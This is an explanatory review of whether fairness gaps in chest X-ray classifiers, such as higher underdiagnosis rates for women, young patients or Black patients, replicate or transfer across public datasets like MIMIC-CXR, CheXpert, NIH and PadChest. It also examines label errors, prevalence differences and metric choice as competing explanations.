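# Replicating subgroup disparities across chest X-ray datasets: when fairness findings transfer between hospitals

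## Classifiers, datasets and measures of a subgroup gap

A chest X-ray classifier is a program that estimates which abnormalities appear in a chest X-ray, such as fluid around the lungs or an enlarged heart. Researchers build one by training a neural network on many thousands of hospital images, each paired with the findings a radiologist reported. A hospital could use the program for triage, moving the patients who look sickest to the front of the queue. In *CheXclusion*, Seyyed-Kalantari, Liu and colleagues (2020) trained classifiers on three large public datasets and found that they detected disease at different rates in women and men, in younger and older patients, and, where the data allowed, in patients of different race and insurance. Most public chest X-ray datasets come from a single hospital or health system, as Rafferty and Rajan (2025) point out in *Limitations of Public Chest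 Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*. A difference between patient groups at one hospital may or may not appear at another, and researchers disagree about which to expect.

### From image to score to decision

The classifiers in *CheXclusion* are typical. Software shrinks each X-ray to 256 by 256 pixels and feeds it to a 121-layer network already trained to recognise objects in ordinary photographs. The network outputs 14 scores between 0 and 1, one for each label in the dataset. Further training adjusts the network until the scores match the labels as closely as possible. In two of the three datasets, one of the labels is No Finding, which marks an X-ray with no listed abnormality. Other designs also produce scores. For example, *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues, 2026) left large pretrained image networks unchanged and fitted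 a simple statistical model on top of them for each finding.

To turn a score into a decision, somebody has to pick a threshold, and the program calls an image positive when its score reaches it. In *Improving the Fairness of Chest X-ray Classifiers*, Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues (2022) write the image as $X$ and the score as $S = h(X)$, so the call is positive when $S \geq \tau$. There is no single right value of $\tau$. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues chose the value that maximised the F1 score on images held back from training; F1 is higher when a model catches more true cases and raises fewer false alarms. Lotfinia and colleagues chose the value at which the model caught 80% of the held-back images with the finding. Both studies used a shared threshold, meaning the same one for all patient groups. Because error rates change with the threshold, two teams could report different gaps from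 identical scores.

### The measures, on one table

In this example, which uses made-up counts, a model scores images for No Finding in two groups of patients, A and B. Each group has 100 images with no listed abnormality and 100 that show some disease. The threshold is 0.6.

| Score for No Finding | A, healthy | A, sick | B, healthy | B, sick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.3 | 10 | 60 | 5 | 45 |
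| From 0.3 to just under 0.6 | 30 | 30 | 15 | 35 |
| 0.6 or more (positive call) | 60 | 10 | 80 | 20 |

Sensitivity, also called the true positive rate or recall, is the share of images with the finding that the model calls positive. Here the finding is the label No Finding, and sensitivity is 60% in group A and 80% in group B. The false negative rate is the remainder, 40% in A and 20% in B. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of images without the finding that the model calls positive, 10% in A and 20% in B. Some papers instead report specificity, which is one minus the FPR.

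All of these measures depend on the threshold, but the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) does not. It is the probability that a random image with the label scores higher than a random image without it, with a tie counting as half. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1.0 is a perfect ranking. Group A has 100 × 100 = 10,000 such pairs. If all scores within a band count as tied, the healthy image scores higher in 7,200 pairs and ties in 2,100, which gives (7,200 + 1,050) / 10,000 = 0.825. In group B, the healthy image scores higher in 7,075 pairs and ties in 2,350, which also gives 0.825. The model therefore ranks the images of both groups equally well, but its FPR is twice as high in group B because scores in that group are higher overall and the threshold is the same.

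A positive call on No Finding means that the patient is healthy, so a false positive is a sick patient whom the program calls healthy. This error is called underdiagnosis. In the table it happens to 10 of 100 sick patients in group A and to 20 of 100 in group B, and in a triage queue those patients would go to the back. In *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021) define the underdiagnosis rate as the FPR on No Finding. On a disease label such as pneumothorax (air between the lung and the chest wall), a positive call means disease, so a patient whom the program misses is a false negative. In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) therefore use the FPR for No Finding and the false negative rate for every disease. The two rates are not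 quite interchangeable, because a program that misses a pneumothorax may still flag something else in the same image, and then the patient does see a doctor.

The opposite error, overdiagnosis, is failing to label a healthy patient as healthy. In the table, the program does this to 40 healthy patients in group A and only 20 in group B, so group B has less overdiagnosis, although it has more underdiagnosis. Zhang and colleagues note that in such a case nobody can tell which group is worse off without deciding how serious each kind of mistake is. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues treat underdiagnosis as more serious, arguing that a patient with a wrong diagnosis still receives care, during which a clinician can correct it.

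A subgroup gap is the difference in one of these measures between two groups. In the example, the FPR gap, B minus A, is +10 percentage points. *CheXclusion* also keeps the sign. For sex, it subtracts the rate for men from the rate for women, and for attributes with more than two groups, it subtracts the median of the group rates from each group's rate. Lotfinia and colleagues instead subtract the smallest group value from the largest, so their gap is never negative, and they name the highest and lowest groups separately. The sign is essential for comparing hospitals, because two opposite disparities can have the same unsigned gap. If a program's underdiagnosis rate is five points higher for women in one city and five points higher for men in another, the unsigned gap is five points in both.

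### The six public datasets

Much of the evidence comes from six collections. *MIMIC-CXR, a de-identified publicly available database of chest radiographs with free-text reports* (Johnson, Pollard and colleagues, 2019) describes the chest X-rays of patients who had one taken in the emergency department of a Boston hospital between 2011 and 2016. For *CheXpert*, Irvin, Rajpurkar and colleagues (2019) gathered X-rays of inpatients and outpatients at Stanford and wrote a labeller, a program that turns the radiologist's written report into labels. Wang, Peng and colleagues (2017) described the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) collection in *ChestX-ray8* and later extended it to 14 diseases as ChestX-ray14. For the Spanish collection *PadChest*, Bustos, Salinas and colleagues (2019) had physicians label 27% of the reports and trained a neural network on those to label the rest. For the Vietnamese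 collection *VinDr-CXR*, Nguyen, Lam and colleagues (2022) had radiologists label the images rather than the reports, with three radiologists for each training image and five for each test image. Radiologists also labelled SIIM-ACR, which two American radiology societies released for work on pneumothorax.

The sizes below are for the full releases, except for SIIM-ACR. Its size and all the prevalences come from Yang and colleagues, who left out images of patients with no recorded age or sex.

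| Dataset | Place | Images (patients) | Source of labels | Patient attributes | No Finding | Effusion | Pneumothorax | Enlarged heart |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR | Boston, US | 377,110 (65,379) | Labeller, from reports | Sex, age; race and insurance through linked hospital records | 39.8% | 20.0% | 3.4% | 14.9% |
| CheXpert | Stanford, US | 224,316 (65,240) | Labeller, from reports | Sex, age; race and insurance in later releases | 10.0% | 38.6% | 8.7% | 12.1% |
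| NIH ChestX-ray14 | Bethesda, US | 112,120 (30,805) | A different labeller, from reports | Sex, age | 53.8% | 11.9% | 4.7% | 2.5% |
| PadChest | Alicante, Spain | 160,868 (about 67,000) | Physicians (27%), neural network (73%), from reports | Sex, birth year | 34.9% | 5.9% | 0.3% | 9.5% |
| VinDr-CXR | Hanoi, Vietnam (two hospitals) | 18,000 (no patient identifiers) | Radiologists, from images | Sex and age for some images | 41.2% | 7.5% | 0.7% | 22.6% |
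| SIIM-ACR | Bethesda, US | 11,582 | Radiologists, from images | Sex, age | – | – | 28.4% | – |

Differences in the No Finding column are the hardest to interpret. The label covers 39.8% of images in MIMIC-CXR, 10.0% in CheXpert and 53.8% in NIH. Some of this variation comes from the patients, since the NIH hospital, for instance, admits only people with an illness that its institutes are studying. Some comes from how the label is defined. The CheXpert labeller assigns No Finding when the report mentions no listed disease as present or possible, while the NIH label means that none of 14 diseases on a different list was found. A hernia alone rules out No Finding at NIH but not in CheXpert, and a fracture alone rules it out in CheXpert but not at NIH. When Wang and colleagues lengthened their list from eight diseases to 14 and revised the labels, the share of images without findings fell from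 77% to 54%. The share also depends on which images are included. No Finding covers about 70% of the full VinDr-CXR release but 41.2% of the part with known age and sex. Underdiagnosis is an error on sick patients, and the datasets define "sick" differently, so an FPR on No Finding does not measure exactly the same thing in any two of them. Labellers also make mistakes.

Findings about race are also hard to replicate. Of the six datasets, only MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert report race, so a finding in one can be checked only in the other, and both come from American teaching hospitals. Images of Black patients make up only 15.6% of MIMIC-CXR and 5.4% of CheXpert in the data used by Yang and colleagues. In their 2021 study, Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues had race data only for MIMIC-CXR, so their result for Black and Hispanic patients came from one hospital in Boston.

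The six collections are not all independent tests. *Leveraging anatomical constraints with uncertainty for pneumothorax segmentation* notes that SIIM-ACR is a subset of the NIH images with new annotations, so agreement between those two would be weak evidence of replication.

The images also differ between datasets, partly in their view, which is the direction of the X-ray beam. In a posteroanterior (PA) image the beam enters through the back, usually with the patient standing. In an anteroposterior (AP) image it enters through the front, often because the patient cannot leave the bed. About a third of MIMIC-CXR images are portable AP images, whereas VinDr-CXR has only PA images. Bustos and colleagues warn that the AP view magnifies the heart, which can lead a model to report a normal heart as enlarged. Rafferty and Rajan compared only PA images from four of the datasets, and their program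 could still identify which dataset an image came from with near-perfect accuracy.

### Replication and transfer

A claim that a subgroup gap holds at another hospital can refer to either replication or transfer. In a replication, researchers repeat a study's whole procedure on an independent dataset, usually training a new model there, to see whether the procedure produces the same gap again. In a transfer, they run the original trained model on another hospital's images to see whether that model still shows the gap.

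Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues (2021) trained separate models on MIMIC-CXR, CheXpert and NIH and compared underdiagnosis rates between the sexes in each, measured as the false positive rate (FPR) for the No Finding label. The rate was higher for women in MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert but higher for men in NIH, so the direction of the sex gap did not replicate across all three datasets.

Yang and colleagues trained a No Finding model on CheXpert and found that its near-zero FPR gap between women and men did not transfer to MIMIC-CXR. The gap was −0.1 percentage points on CheXpert images and 3.2 points on MIMIC-CXR images, where the model underdiagnosed women more often. The FPR was higher on MIMIC-CXR than on CheXpert by 3.9 points for women and 0.8 points for men.

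The two studies also report different results on CheXpert. The 2021 models underdiagnosed women more than men, while the 2024 model showed almost no difference between them, although both teams chose the threshold that maximised F1. Yang and colleagues picked their model as an illustration, so this comparison is weak evidence. Still, it suggests that a gap can vary even between models trained on data from the same hospital.

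Researchers draw three conclusions from such results. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues hold that the disparities are systematic, that they probably come from unequal care reflected in the data, and that other algorithms should reproduce them. Others answer that flaws in the datasets can produce such gaps. Lotfinia and colleagues cite Bernhardt and colleagues on group differences in disease prevalence and label quality, and Mukherjee and colleagues on confounding factors. Yang and colleagues' results support a third view, that a gap is specific to one model at one hospital, so each hospital has to measure it on its own patients.

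## The case that the disparities are systematic

The best argument that the disparities are systematic comes from comparing hospitals. Suppose a classifier trained in Boston misses disease more often in young patients than in older ones, and a second classifier, trained by the same method at Stanford, does the same. The two hospitals have different patients, scanners and radiologists. A quirk of the Boston data, such as a batch of wrongly labelled images, could explain the first result but not the second. The more hospitals show the gap, the more likely it is to have a common cause.

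In their 2021 study of underdiagnosis, Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues propose unequal care as the cause of the disparities. Earlier research found that doctors underdiagnose women, Black patients and patients of low socioeconomic status in other areas of care. The training labels come from clinical records, so they may leave out the same diagnoses, and a model trained on them can repeat those omissions and add its own errors in the same direction. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues also say the findings might not replicate where sex or race plays a different role in care, or where health insurance works differently.

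Showing that the disparities are systematic requires several independent hospitals. If a sex gap were equally likely to go either way at each hospital, three hospitals would all agree a quarter of the time. MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert also share a labeller and a list of labels, so a fault in the labeller or the list would show up at both hospitals and look like a replication.

### Sensitivity gaps in CheXclusion

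*CheXclusion* includes separate models for MIMIC-CXR, CheXpert and NIH, and one trained on all three datasets combined, with 707,626 images from 129,819 patients. The combined dataset keeps only the eight labels that all three share. For each label, Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues calculated the gap in sensitivity between the best-served and worst-served groups, then averaged the gaps over the labels. The table gives these averages in percentage points. Excluding No Finding, its last column shows which group most often had the lower sensitivity (for sex) or fell below the median group (for the other attributes).

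| Attribute | Dataset | Average gap | Smallest gap | Largest gap | Group most often behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | MIMIC-CXR | 7.2 | 1.1 (edema) | 15.1 (enlarged cardiomediastinum) | Women, 10 of 13 labels |
| Sex | CheXpert | 6.2 | 0.0 (edema) | 13.9 (consolidation) | Women, 7 of 13 |
| Sex | NIH | 19.0 | 0.1 (mass) | 39.3 (enlarged heart) | Women, 8 of 14 |
| Sex | Combined | 4.5 | 0.1 (effusion) | 10.5 (pneumonia) | Women, 4 of 7 |
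| Age | MIMIC-CXR | 24.5 | 9.1 (support devices) | 44.0 (enlarged heart) | 0–20 and 20–40, 7 of 13 each |
| Age | CheXpert | 27.0 | 8.4 (support devices) | 60.4 (No Finding) | 0–20, 20–40 and over 80, 7 of 13 each |
| Age | NIH | 41.3 | 18.8 (infiltration) | 100 (emphysema) | 60–80, 7 of 14 |
| Age | Combined | 21.5 | 11.5 (effusion) | 44.4 (No Finding) | 0–20, 5 of 7 |
| Race | MIMIC-CXR | 22.6 | 11.9 (No Finding) | 44.0 (pneumonia) | Hispanic, 9 of 13 |
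| Insurance | MIMIC-CXR | 10.0 | 2.1 (support devices) | 19.0 (other pleural disease) | Medicaid, 10 of 13 |

Every dataset has gaps for every attribute, but this is weak evidence that the disparities are systematic. Sampling noise makes the average of unsigned gaps greater than zero even when the groups do not really differ, and the effect is larger in smaller test sets. The average age gap grows as the test set shrinks, from the combined set (65,068 images) to MIMIC-CXR (36,421), CheXpert (22,274) and NIH (6,373). The sex gap nearly follows the same order. The published confidence intervals do not rule out sampling noise, because they come from five training runs tested on the same patients and so do not include the variation from which patients were in the test set.

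The same doubt applies to the combined dataset. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues suggest that its gaps are smallest because mixing hospitals dilutes the bias in how each one collected its data. That may be right, but the combined model also had the largest test set and an easier list of labels. The eight shared labels exclude enlarged cardiomediastinum, which had the widest sex gap in MIMIC-CXR, and emphysema, which had the widest age gap in the NIH dataset. A fair comparison would score all four models on the same eight labels.

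The age and sex rows also aren't directly comparable, because the age gap is the difference between the highest and lowest of five groups, while the sex gap is the difference between two. If every group had equal noise and there were no real differences, the age gap would average about twice the sex gap. The age gap is 3.4 times the sex gap in MIMIC-CXR and 4.4 times in CheXpert, so age probably matters more in those datasets. At NIH the ratio is 2.2, which is about what noise alone would produce.

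### Underdiagnosis in the same models

The 2021 study reused the *CheXclusion* models, except for the NIH model, which Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues retrained to add the label No Finding. Because both studies measured largely the same models, their agreement does not count as a replication.

In MIMIC-CXR, the models underdiagnosed women, patients under 20, Black patients, Hispanic patients and patients on Medicaid (public insurance for people on low incomes) more often than other patients. Belonging to two of these groups often raised the rate further. The rate was higher for Hispanic women than for white women, and it was highest for patients under 20 who were also female, Black or on Medicaid. However, the smallest intersectional groups did not consistently have the highest rates. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues excluded groups with 15 or fewer members. They also excluded patients on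 Medicare, because most people with that insurance are older.

| Most underdiagnosed group | MIMIC-CXR | CheXpert | NIH | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By sex | Women | Women | Men | Women |
| By age | 0–20 | 20–40 | Over 80 | 0–20 |
| By age, among women only | 0–20 | 20–40 | 0–20 | 0–20 |

More than half of the images in the combined column come from MIMIC-CXR, so it does not count as a fourth hospital. That leaves two hospitals against one. The CheXpert result is also weaker than it looks, because Seyyed-Kalantari, Liu and colleagues describe the rate for women there as only slightly higher in the supplement to their preprint, *Medical Imaging Algorithms Exacerbate Biases in Underdiagnosis*. The opposing NIH result for patients over 80 rests on 37 test images. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues point out that NIH has only frontal images, different labels and specially selected patients,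 any of which could explain the reversal. If so, we cannot expect hospitals that differ in these ways to share a gap.

In every dataset, groups with more underdiagnosis had less overdiagnosis, except among the youngest and oldest patients at NIH. If a model were simply worse at reading a group's images, both error rates should rise. Instead, the model was more likely to label patients in the underdiagnosed groups healthy, whether or not they were. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues take this as a sign of selective underdiagnosis. The pattern is good evidence against random error, but it does not identify the cause, and critics of the study argue that flaws in the datasets can shift the scores in the same way.

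The choice of measure can also change which groups appear worse off. Women and young patients had higher underdiagnosis rates, but among patients the model labeled healthy, the share who were sick tended to be lower in these groups. A smaller proportion of them are sick to begin with, so a "healthy" label is more often correct.

### Age gaps

If medical care causes the gaps, quite different kinds of models should show them too. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested CheXzero, a vision-language model trained on MIMIC-CXR images and the text of their reports. CheXzero scores an image for pneumonia by comparing how well it matches a sentence stating that the patient has pneumonia and one stating the opposite. Because its training used no disease labels, labelling errors cannot have affected it, although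 omissions in the radiologists' reports could have.

On MIMIC-CXR, CheXzero underdiagnosed patients aged 18 to 40 most. The false positive rate on No Finding differed by around 20 points between women in that age group and women over 80. Each of the two groups had more than 25,000 images, so a gap of that size is not sampling noise. Yang, Liu and colleagues also ran the model on CheXpert, NIH, PadChest and VinDr-CXR, which tests transfer rather than replication. They report that the disparities stayed consistent on CheXpert, NIH and VinDr-CXR. If a model from Boston shows disparities in the same direction on NIH images, the reversal in the 2021 study probably came from training on NIH data rather than from the patients in the test set.

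The PadChest analysis covered 48 findings, each with more than 100 images and an AUROC of at least 0.7, among the 39,053 images that physicians had labelled. For 45 of the 48, the false negative rate differed by more than 20 points between patients aged 18 to 40 and those over 80. The largest gap was 100 points, for tracheostomy tubes (breathing tubes through the neck), where the model missed every case in one group and none in the other. That figure deserves little weight because only 163 images showed such a tube, and patients aged 18 to 40 make up about 9% of PadChest, so the younger group may have had about 14 images. The count of 45 is stronger evidence. For a finding with just 100 images, spread over the ages as PadChest is and missed half the time, chance alone would produce an age gap above 20 points about three times in ten, but it would not do so for nearly every finding.

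Other audits also find that age matters most, though they add evidence from fewer hospitals than their size suggests. *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays* (Sourget, Restrepo and colleagues, 2025) compared six models, including CheXzero, that learned by matching images to text. It used three datasets but measured subgroup gaps only on 8,950 images from MIMIC-CXR. It used the other two to test whether the models rely on chest drains to recognise a pneumothorax. Performance varied more with age than with sex or race, and the age pattern was similar across the models. Results for patients aged 18 to 25 were unstable because few of them had each disease.

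In *Demographic Bias in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, a 2025 conference abstract, Chavoshi, Li and colleagues tested three foundation models on 1,304,022 images. Foundation models are large networks that developers train once and then adapt to many tasks. The researchers added two kinds of simple classifier to each model to separate normal from abnormal images. Under both classifiers, the gaps between the best and worst groups were widest for age, at up to 27.8 points for underdiagnosis and 29.8 for overdiagnosis. With so many images, noise is unlikely to explain the overall pattern. But the abstract does not name the hospitals, so readers can't tell from it whether the finding held at a new one.

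Which age group loses is less stable than the fact that one does. Rafferty and Rajan trained separate models on PA images from three datasets and averaged the results over six labels:

| Dataset | AUROC, under 40 | AUROC, 40–64 | AUROC, 65 and over | AUROC, women / men | Sensitivity, women / men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert | 0.597 | 0.883 | 0.746 | 0.798 / 0.853 | 78.3% / 75.0% |
| NIH | 0.851 | 0.938 | 0.612 | 0.901 / 0.933 | 81.2% / 89.4% |
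| PadChest | 0.682 | 0.966 | 0.824 | 0.913 / 0.958 | 79.2% / 74.6% |

The middle age group had the best results in every dataset. Results were worst for the young in CheXpert and PadChest but for the old in NIH, and in each case the group with the worst results was also the smallest. The disadvantage that replicated was therefore for whichever age group was scarce, which suggests a shortage of training images more than unequal care. But scarcity cannot fully explain the disparities, because CheXzero favoured patients over 80 in MIMIC-CXR, where they are about as numerous as those aged 18 to 40.

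Some of the age gap may come from the images themselves. In *Bias-constrained multimodal intelligence for equitable and reliable clinical AI* (2026), the accuracy of three radiologists working without AI varied by 11.8 to 14.4 points across four age groups, compared with 5.7 points for the model under test. The model did worse on the two older groups, whereas underdiagnosis mostly affects the young. Both can be true because older patients tend to have more disease, and so more findings to misread, while young patients who have disease are easier to mistake for healthy.

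At least one paper, *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026), reports no statistically significant age or sex disparity on NIH images after a correction for testing many differences at once. A non-significant difference can still be real, but the result is a reason not to assume that every model has the gap.

### Sex gaps

*CheXclusion* found that women were the worse-served sex in all four rows of the table, and Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues call them universally the least favoured. But women fared worse on only slightly more than half the labels in most rows, with counts such as 7 of 13 and 8 of 14. Only MIMIC-CXR shows a clear imbalance, at 10 of 13, and 13 coin tosses would give a split at least that uneven about 9% of the time. At NIH, the direction depended on the disease. Sensitivity for women was 15.5 points lower than for men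 for consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or other material) and 7.9 points lower for nodules, but 4.7 points higher for pneumothorax.

CheXzero underdiagnosed women more than men in MIMIC-CXR. In PadChest, Yang, Liu and colleagues found a sex gap above five points for 31 of the 48 findings, but this is much weaker evidence than the matching count for age. The largest sex gap, 24.1 points, was for multiple nodules, which appeared in only 102 images. With about 51 images for each sex and half the cases missed, chance could shift the gap by 19 points in either direction, and a gap above five points would appear about 60% of the time even if there were no real difference. Findings with many more images are less affected, but a five-point threshold is too low for the rare ones. The count also includes gaps in either direction, so it does not show that women fared worse on all 31 findings.

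The sex disparity that replicates best is in how well models rank patients, as measured by AUROC. In Rafferty and Rajan's models, AUROC was lower for women in all three datasets, by 5.5, 3.2 and 4.5 points. The sensitivity gap changed direction in the same models on the same images, with women having higher sensitivity in CheXpert and PadChest but lower sensitivity at NIH. Whether the disparity appears to replicate therefore depends on which metric is reported. Rafferty and Rajan give no confidence intervals, and three gaps could easily point the same way by chance, but their similar sizes make the AUROC result fairly persuasive.

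Changing the model can also change the direction of a disparity within a single dataset. *Intersection of Performance, Interpretability, and Fairness in Neural Prototype Tree* reports sensitivity gaps on NIH images for five versions of a classifier built as a decision tree. Sensitivity was lower for women on most labels in four versions and for men in the fifth, and the average gap shrank from 5.4 points to 1.3 across the versions. Sensitivity was lower for patients aged up to 25 in all five versions, on at least 12 of 14 labels. This is further evidence that the age gap is more reliable than the sex gap, although it contradicts *CheXclusion*, which found the worst results at NIH for patients aged 60 to 80.

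### Race and insurance gaps

Nearly all the evidence on race comes from MIMIC-CXR. In *CheXclusion*, the models most often disadvantaged Hispanic patients and most often favored white patients. CheXzero, like the models in the 2021 study, underdiagnosed Black patients more than others, and Black women still more. These three results show that the gap does not depend on one model or measure, but because they come from the same patients, they cannot show that it exists elsewhere. The evidence on insurance is even thinner, since both studies that measured it used largely the same models.

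*Intersection of Performance, Interpretability, and Fairness in Neural Prototype Tree* comes closest to replicating *CheXclusion*. One version of its decision-tree classifier, trained on CheXpert, had lower sensitivity for Hispanic patients on 11 of 13 labels and higher sensitivity for white patients on 12. *CheXclusion*, which used a different type of model and data from a different hospital, also found Hispanic patients at the low end and white patients at the high end. The average gap was 6.9 points, against 22.6 in *CheXclusion*, so the direction of the disparity was replicated more closely than its size.

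Several newer tests found little difference by race. In the models that Sourget and colleagues tested, the race gaps were small except for Asian patients, whose results varied between models because there were few positive cases. In *Bias-constrained multimodal intelligence for equitable and reliable clinical AI*, accuracy ranged only from 84.9% to 86.1% across Asian, Black and white patients, and differed by less than 1.6 points between the sexes. In *Subgroup performance analysis of adaptation strategies for chest X-ray foundation models*, Gupta, Stanley and colleagues (2026) resampled a MIMIC-CXR test set so that every group had equal weight and the same share of each disease. Gaps by race and sex remained, but their size varied without a consistent pattern across diseases and across the small networks added on top of the foundation model. These tests used AUROC or accuracy, so they do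 not directly contradict the underdiagnosis results.

### Models compared with radiologists

If models amplify the bias in medical care, their gaps should exceed those of doctors reading the same images. Yang, Liu and colleagues compared CheXzero with the average of three radiologists on 666 CheXpert images. The model detected enlarged cardiomediastinum, effusion and lung opacity about as well as the radiologists or better, with AUROCs of 0.917 to 0.938, but its gaps by sex, age and race were wider. The same held on VinDr-CXR, which has no data on race. The p-values are extremely small, but the CheXpert sample is also small. If Black patients are as rare in it as in the full dataset, they account for about 36 of the 666 images, and fewer still show a Black patient with any one disease. In the 2026 comparison by age, however, the radiologists had wider gaps than the model. Some models therefore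 amplify bias on some measures, but this is not a general rule.

The comparison revealed a possible shared mechanism. A simple classifier using CheXzero's internal representation of 480 MIMIC-CXR images, balanced by age, sex and race, identified Black patients with an AUROC of 0.78. Radiologists identified race only marginally better than chance and were much worse than the model at judging age. A model that can recognise a patient's group could use the group to predict disease, and might do so in any hospital. It is much less certain that models actually do this. When Gupta and colleagues built classifiers on different layers of a foundation model, those using the early layers had the largest gaps, even though these layers contained the least information about race.

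## The case that dataset flaws produce the gaps

When models show the same gap at several hospitals, the gap probably has a common cause, but that cause could be a flaw in the data. Suppose two hospitals use the same labeller, and it often mistakes "no evidence of pneumonia" for pneumonia. If its mistakes make a model look worse for young patients in one dataset, they will probably do so in the other. Finding the gap at the second hospital then gives a researcher almost no evidence about whether it is real, because the finding was about equally likely either way. On this view, a gap becomes credible when it persists across different ways of labelling images and selecting patients, and the number of hospitals matters much less.

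Two letters to *Nature Medicine* in 2022 criticised the 2021 underdiagnosis study along these lines, one over labels and disease prevalence and the other over confounding.

### Prevalence, labels and the test set

Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker (2022), in *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis*, distinguish three ways patient groups in a dataset can differ. In a population shift, the groups differ in size or in characteristics such as age. In a prevalence shift, disease is more common in one group. In an annotation shift, similar images get different labels in different groups, for instance because doctors overlook disease more often in one of them.

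They argue that differences in population and prevalence are enough to produce gaps at a shared threshold. In CheXpert, the No Finding label applies to 9% of Black women over 40 and 21% of Black women under 40; for white women, the figures are 7% and 15%. A classifier can estimate age from an X-ray, and it must account for age to estimate well the chance that a patient is healthy. If an image has features that are three times as common in healthy patients as in sick ones, the odds of being healthy rise from 9:91 to 27:91 (23%) for a Black woman over 40, and from 21:79 to 63:79 (44%) for a Black woman under 40. With a threshold of 30%, the model labels the younger woman healthy and the older one sick from the same image features. It will therefore label more young women healthy, whether or not they are, which increases underdiagnosis and reduces overdiagnosis. The 2021 study found this same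 combination.

Bernhardt and colleagues consider such gaps correctable, because the relation between image and disease is the same in every group. Developers can resample the data, reweight the training or adjust the thresholds. An annotation shift is much harder to correct, and Bernhardt and colleagues see relabelling the images as the most effective remedy and perhaps the only one. Developers cannot tell which problem they have from a higher false positive rate (FPR) on No Finding.

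Critics also object to the test data. The 2021 study split each dataset at random into training and test images, so any bias in the labels affected both parts. A model that had learned to repeat the doctors' omissions would match the test labels and might show no gap, while a model that spotted the overlooked disease would be scored as wrong. Interpreting a gap as underdiagnosis by the model requires assuming that the test labels are largely correct. But the training labels come from the same source, so they would be largely correct too, and the model would have had no biased labels to learn from. This is a serious problem for the claim that models learn unequal care from their labels, but less of one for the claim that they treat groups differently.

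Bernhardt and colleagues add that the labels are noisy. The CheXpert labeller's F1 score for No Finding was only 0.76 when Irvin and colleagues compared it with radiologists. Some of the intersectional groups in the 2021 study were also small. Bernhardt and colleagues suggest only that this experiment could not settle whether the models are fair.

### An FPR gap in a perfect model

Label errors can create a gap even when the model is perfect. In a made-up example, groups A and B each have 400 healthy patients and 600 sick ones, and the model classifies every patient correctly. Only group B has label errors, so in group A the model's sensitivity on No Finding is 100% and its FPR is 0%.

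| Labels in group B | Model | Labelled healthy / sick | Measured sensitivity | Measured FPR | Sick patients it calls healthy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 healthy patients labelled sick | Perfect | 340 / 660 | 100% | 9.1% | 0 |
| 60 sick patients labelled healthy | Perfect | 460 / 540 | 87.0% | 0% | 0 |
| 60 sick patients labelled healthy | Repeats the label errors | 460 / 540 | 100% | 0% | 60 |

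In the top row, the model correctly classifies 60 patients in group B as healthy, but they are labeled sick. They count as false positives, for a rate of 60 / 660, or 9.1%. A study would report that the model underdiagnoses group B by 9.1 percentage points more than group A, although it missed no sick patients. In the bottom row, the model misses 60 of the 600 sick patients in group B, and the study finds no gap.

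The middle row shows a weakness in Bernhardt and colleagues' argument. If doctors overlook disease in group B, a perfect model will have lower sensitivity on No Finding for that group, which would count as overdiagnosis in the 2021 study. The groups in that study mostly had the opposite pattern. Underdiagnosis by doctors therefore cannot make a perfect model appear to underdiagnose the same patients. That would happen only if the labels marked healthy patients as sick.

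Such errors can produce a gap even when they are equally frequent in both groups. *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* (Glocker, Jones and colleagues, 2023) used a sample of MIMIC-CXR in which No Finding covers 38% of the images of Black patients and 29% of those of white patients. Suppose the labeller wrongly marked 15% of healthy images as diseased in both groups and made no other mistakes. A perfect model would then have an FPR of 10.8% for Black patients and 7.2% for white patients. The healthier group has more healthy images to mislabel and fewer truly diseased ones, so mislabelled images make up a larger share of those labelled diseased. A uniform labelling fault would produce a gap in the same direction at every hospital where the same group is healthier, and researchers could easily mistake it for a replication.

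### How often the labels are wrong, and for whom

The labels of MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert contain errors of this kind. Rafferty and Rajan asked two radiologists to review 120 images from each dataset, 20 for each of six labels, and say whether they agreed with the label. The table shows how often each radiologist agreed.

| Label | MIMIC-CXR | CheXpert |
|---|---|---|
| No Finding | 85% and 80% | 85% and 75% |
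| Enlarged heart | 80% and 95% | 50% and 65% |
| Pleural effusion | 55% and 70% | 70% and 65% |
| Pneumonia | 45% and 40% | 35% and 15% |
| Pneumothorax | 30% and 40% | 20% and 40% |
| Lung cancer | 15% and 30% | 30% and 40% |
| All 120 images | 52% and 59% | 49% and 50% |

When the radiologists rejected a disease label, they often replaced it with No Finding. Rafferty and Rajan then checked the written reports. In CheXpert, at least one radiologist disagreed with the label on 70 images, and the report supported the radiologist in 64 of these cases and the label in five. The main source of error was therefore the labeller, which handled negation poorly. For example, one MIMIC-CXR report stated that nothing suggested pneumonia, but the labeller recorded pneumonia.

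The sample had as many images of pneumothorax as of No Finding, which is far more common, so the overall figures are not error rates for the datasets. With 20 images per label, an agreement of 85% is compatible with a true rate from about 62% to 97%. Some of the disagreement reflects images that are hard to read, since the two radiologists disagreed with each other on about a fifth of the images. The audit shows that the labeller labels healthy patients as sick, but it did not compare patient groups, so it does not show whether this happens more often in some groups.

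In *From Detection to Mitigation*, Mottez, Fay and colleagues (2025) used a CheXpert test set read by eight radiologists to compare how often a radiologist disagreed with the majority across patient groups. The rate was 9.3% for men and 9.6% for women, 8.8% for younger and 10.0% for older patients (split at age 70), and 9.6% for white and 8.7% for Asian patients. Mottez and colleagues conclude that label noise is probably not a major source of the gaps.

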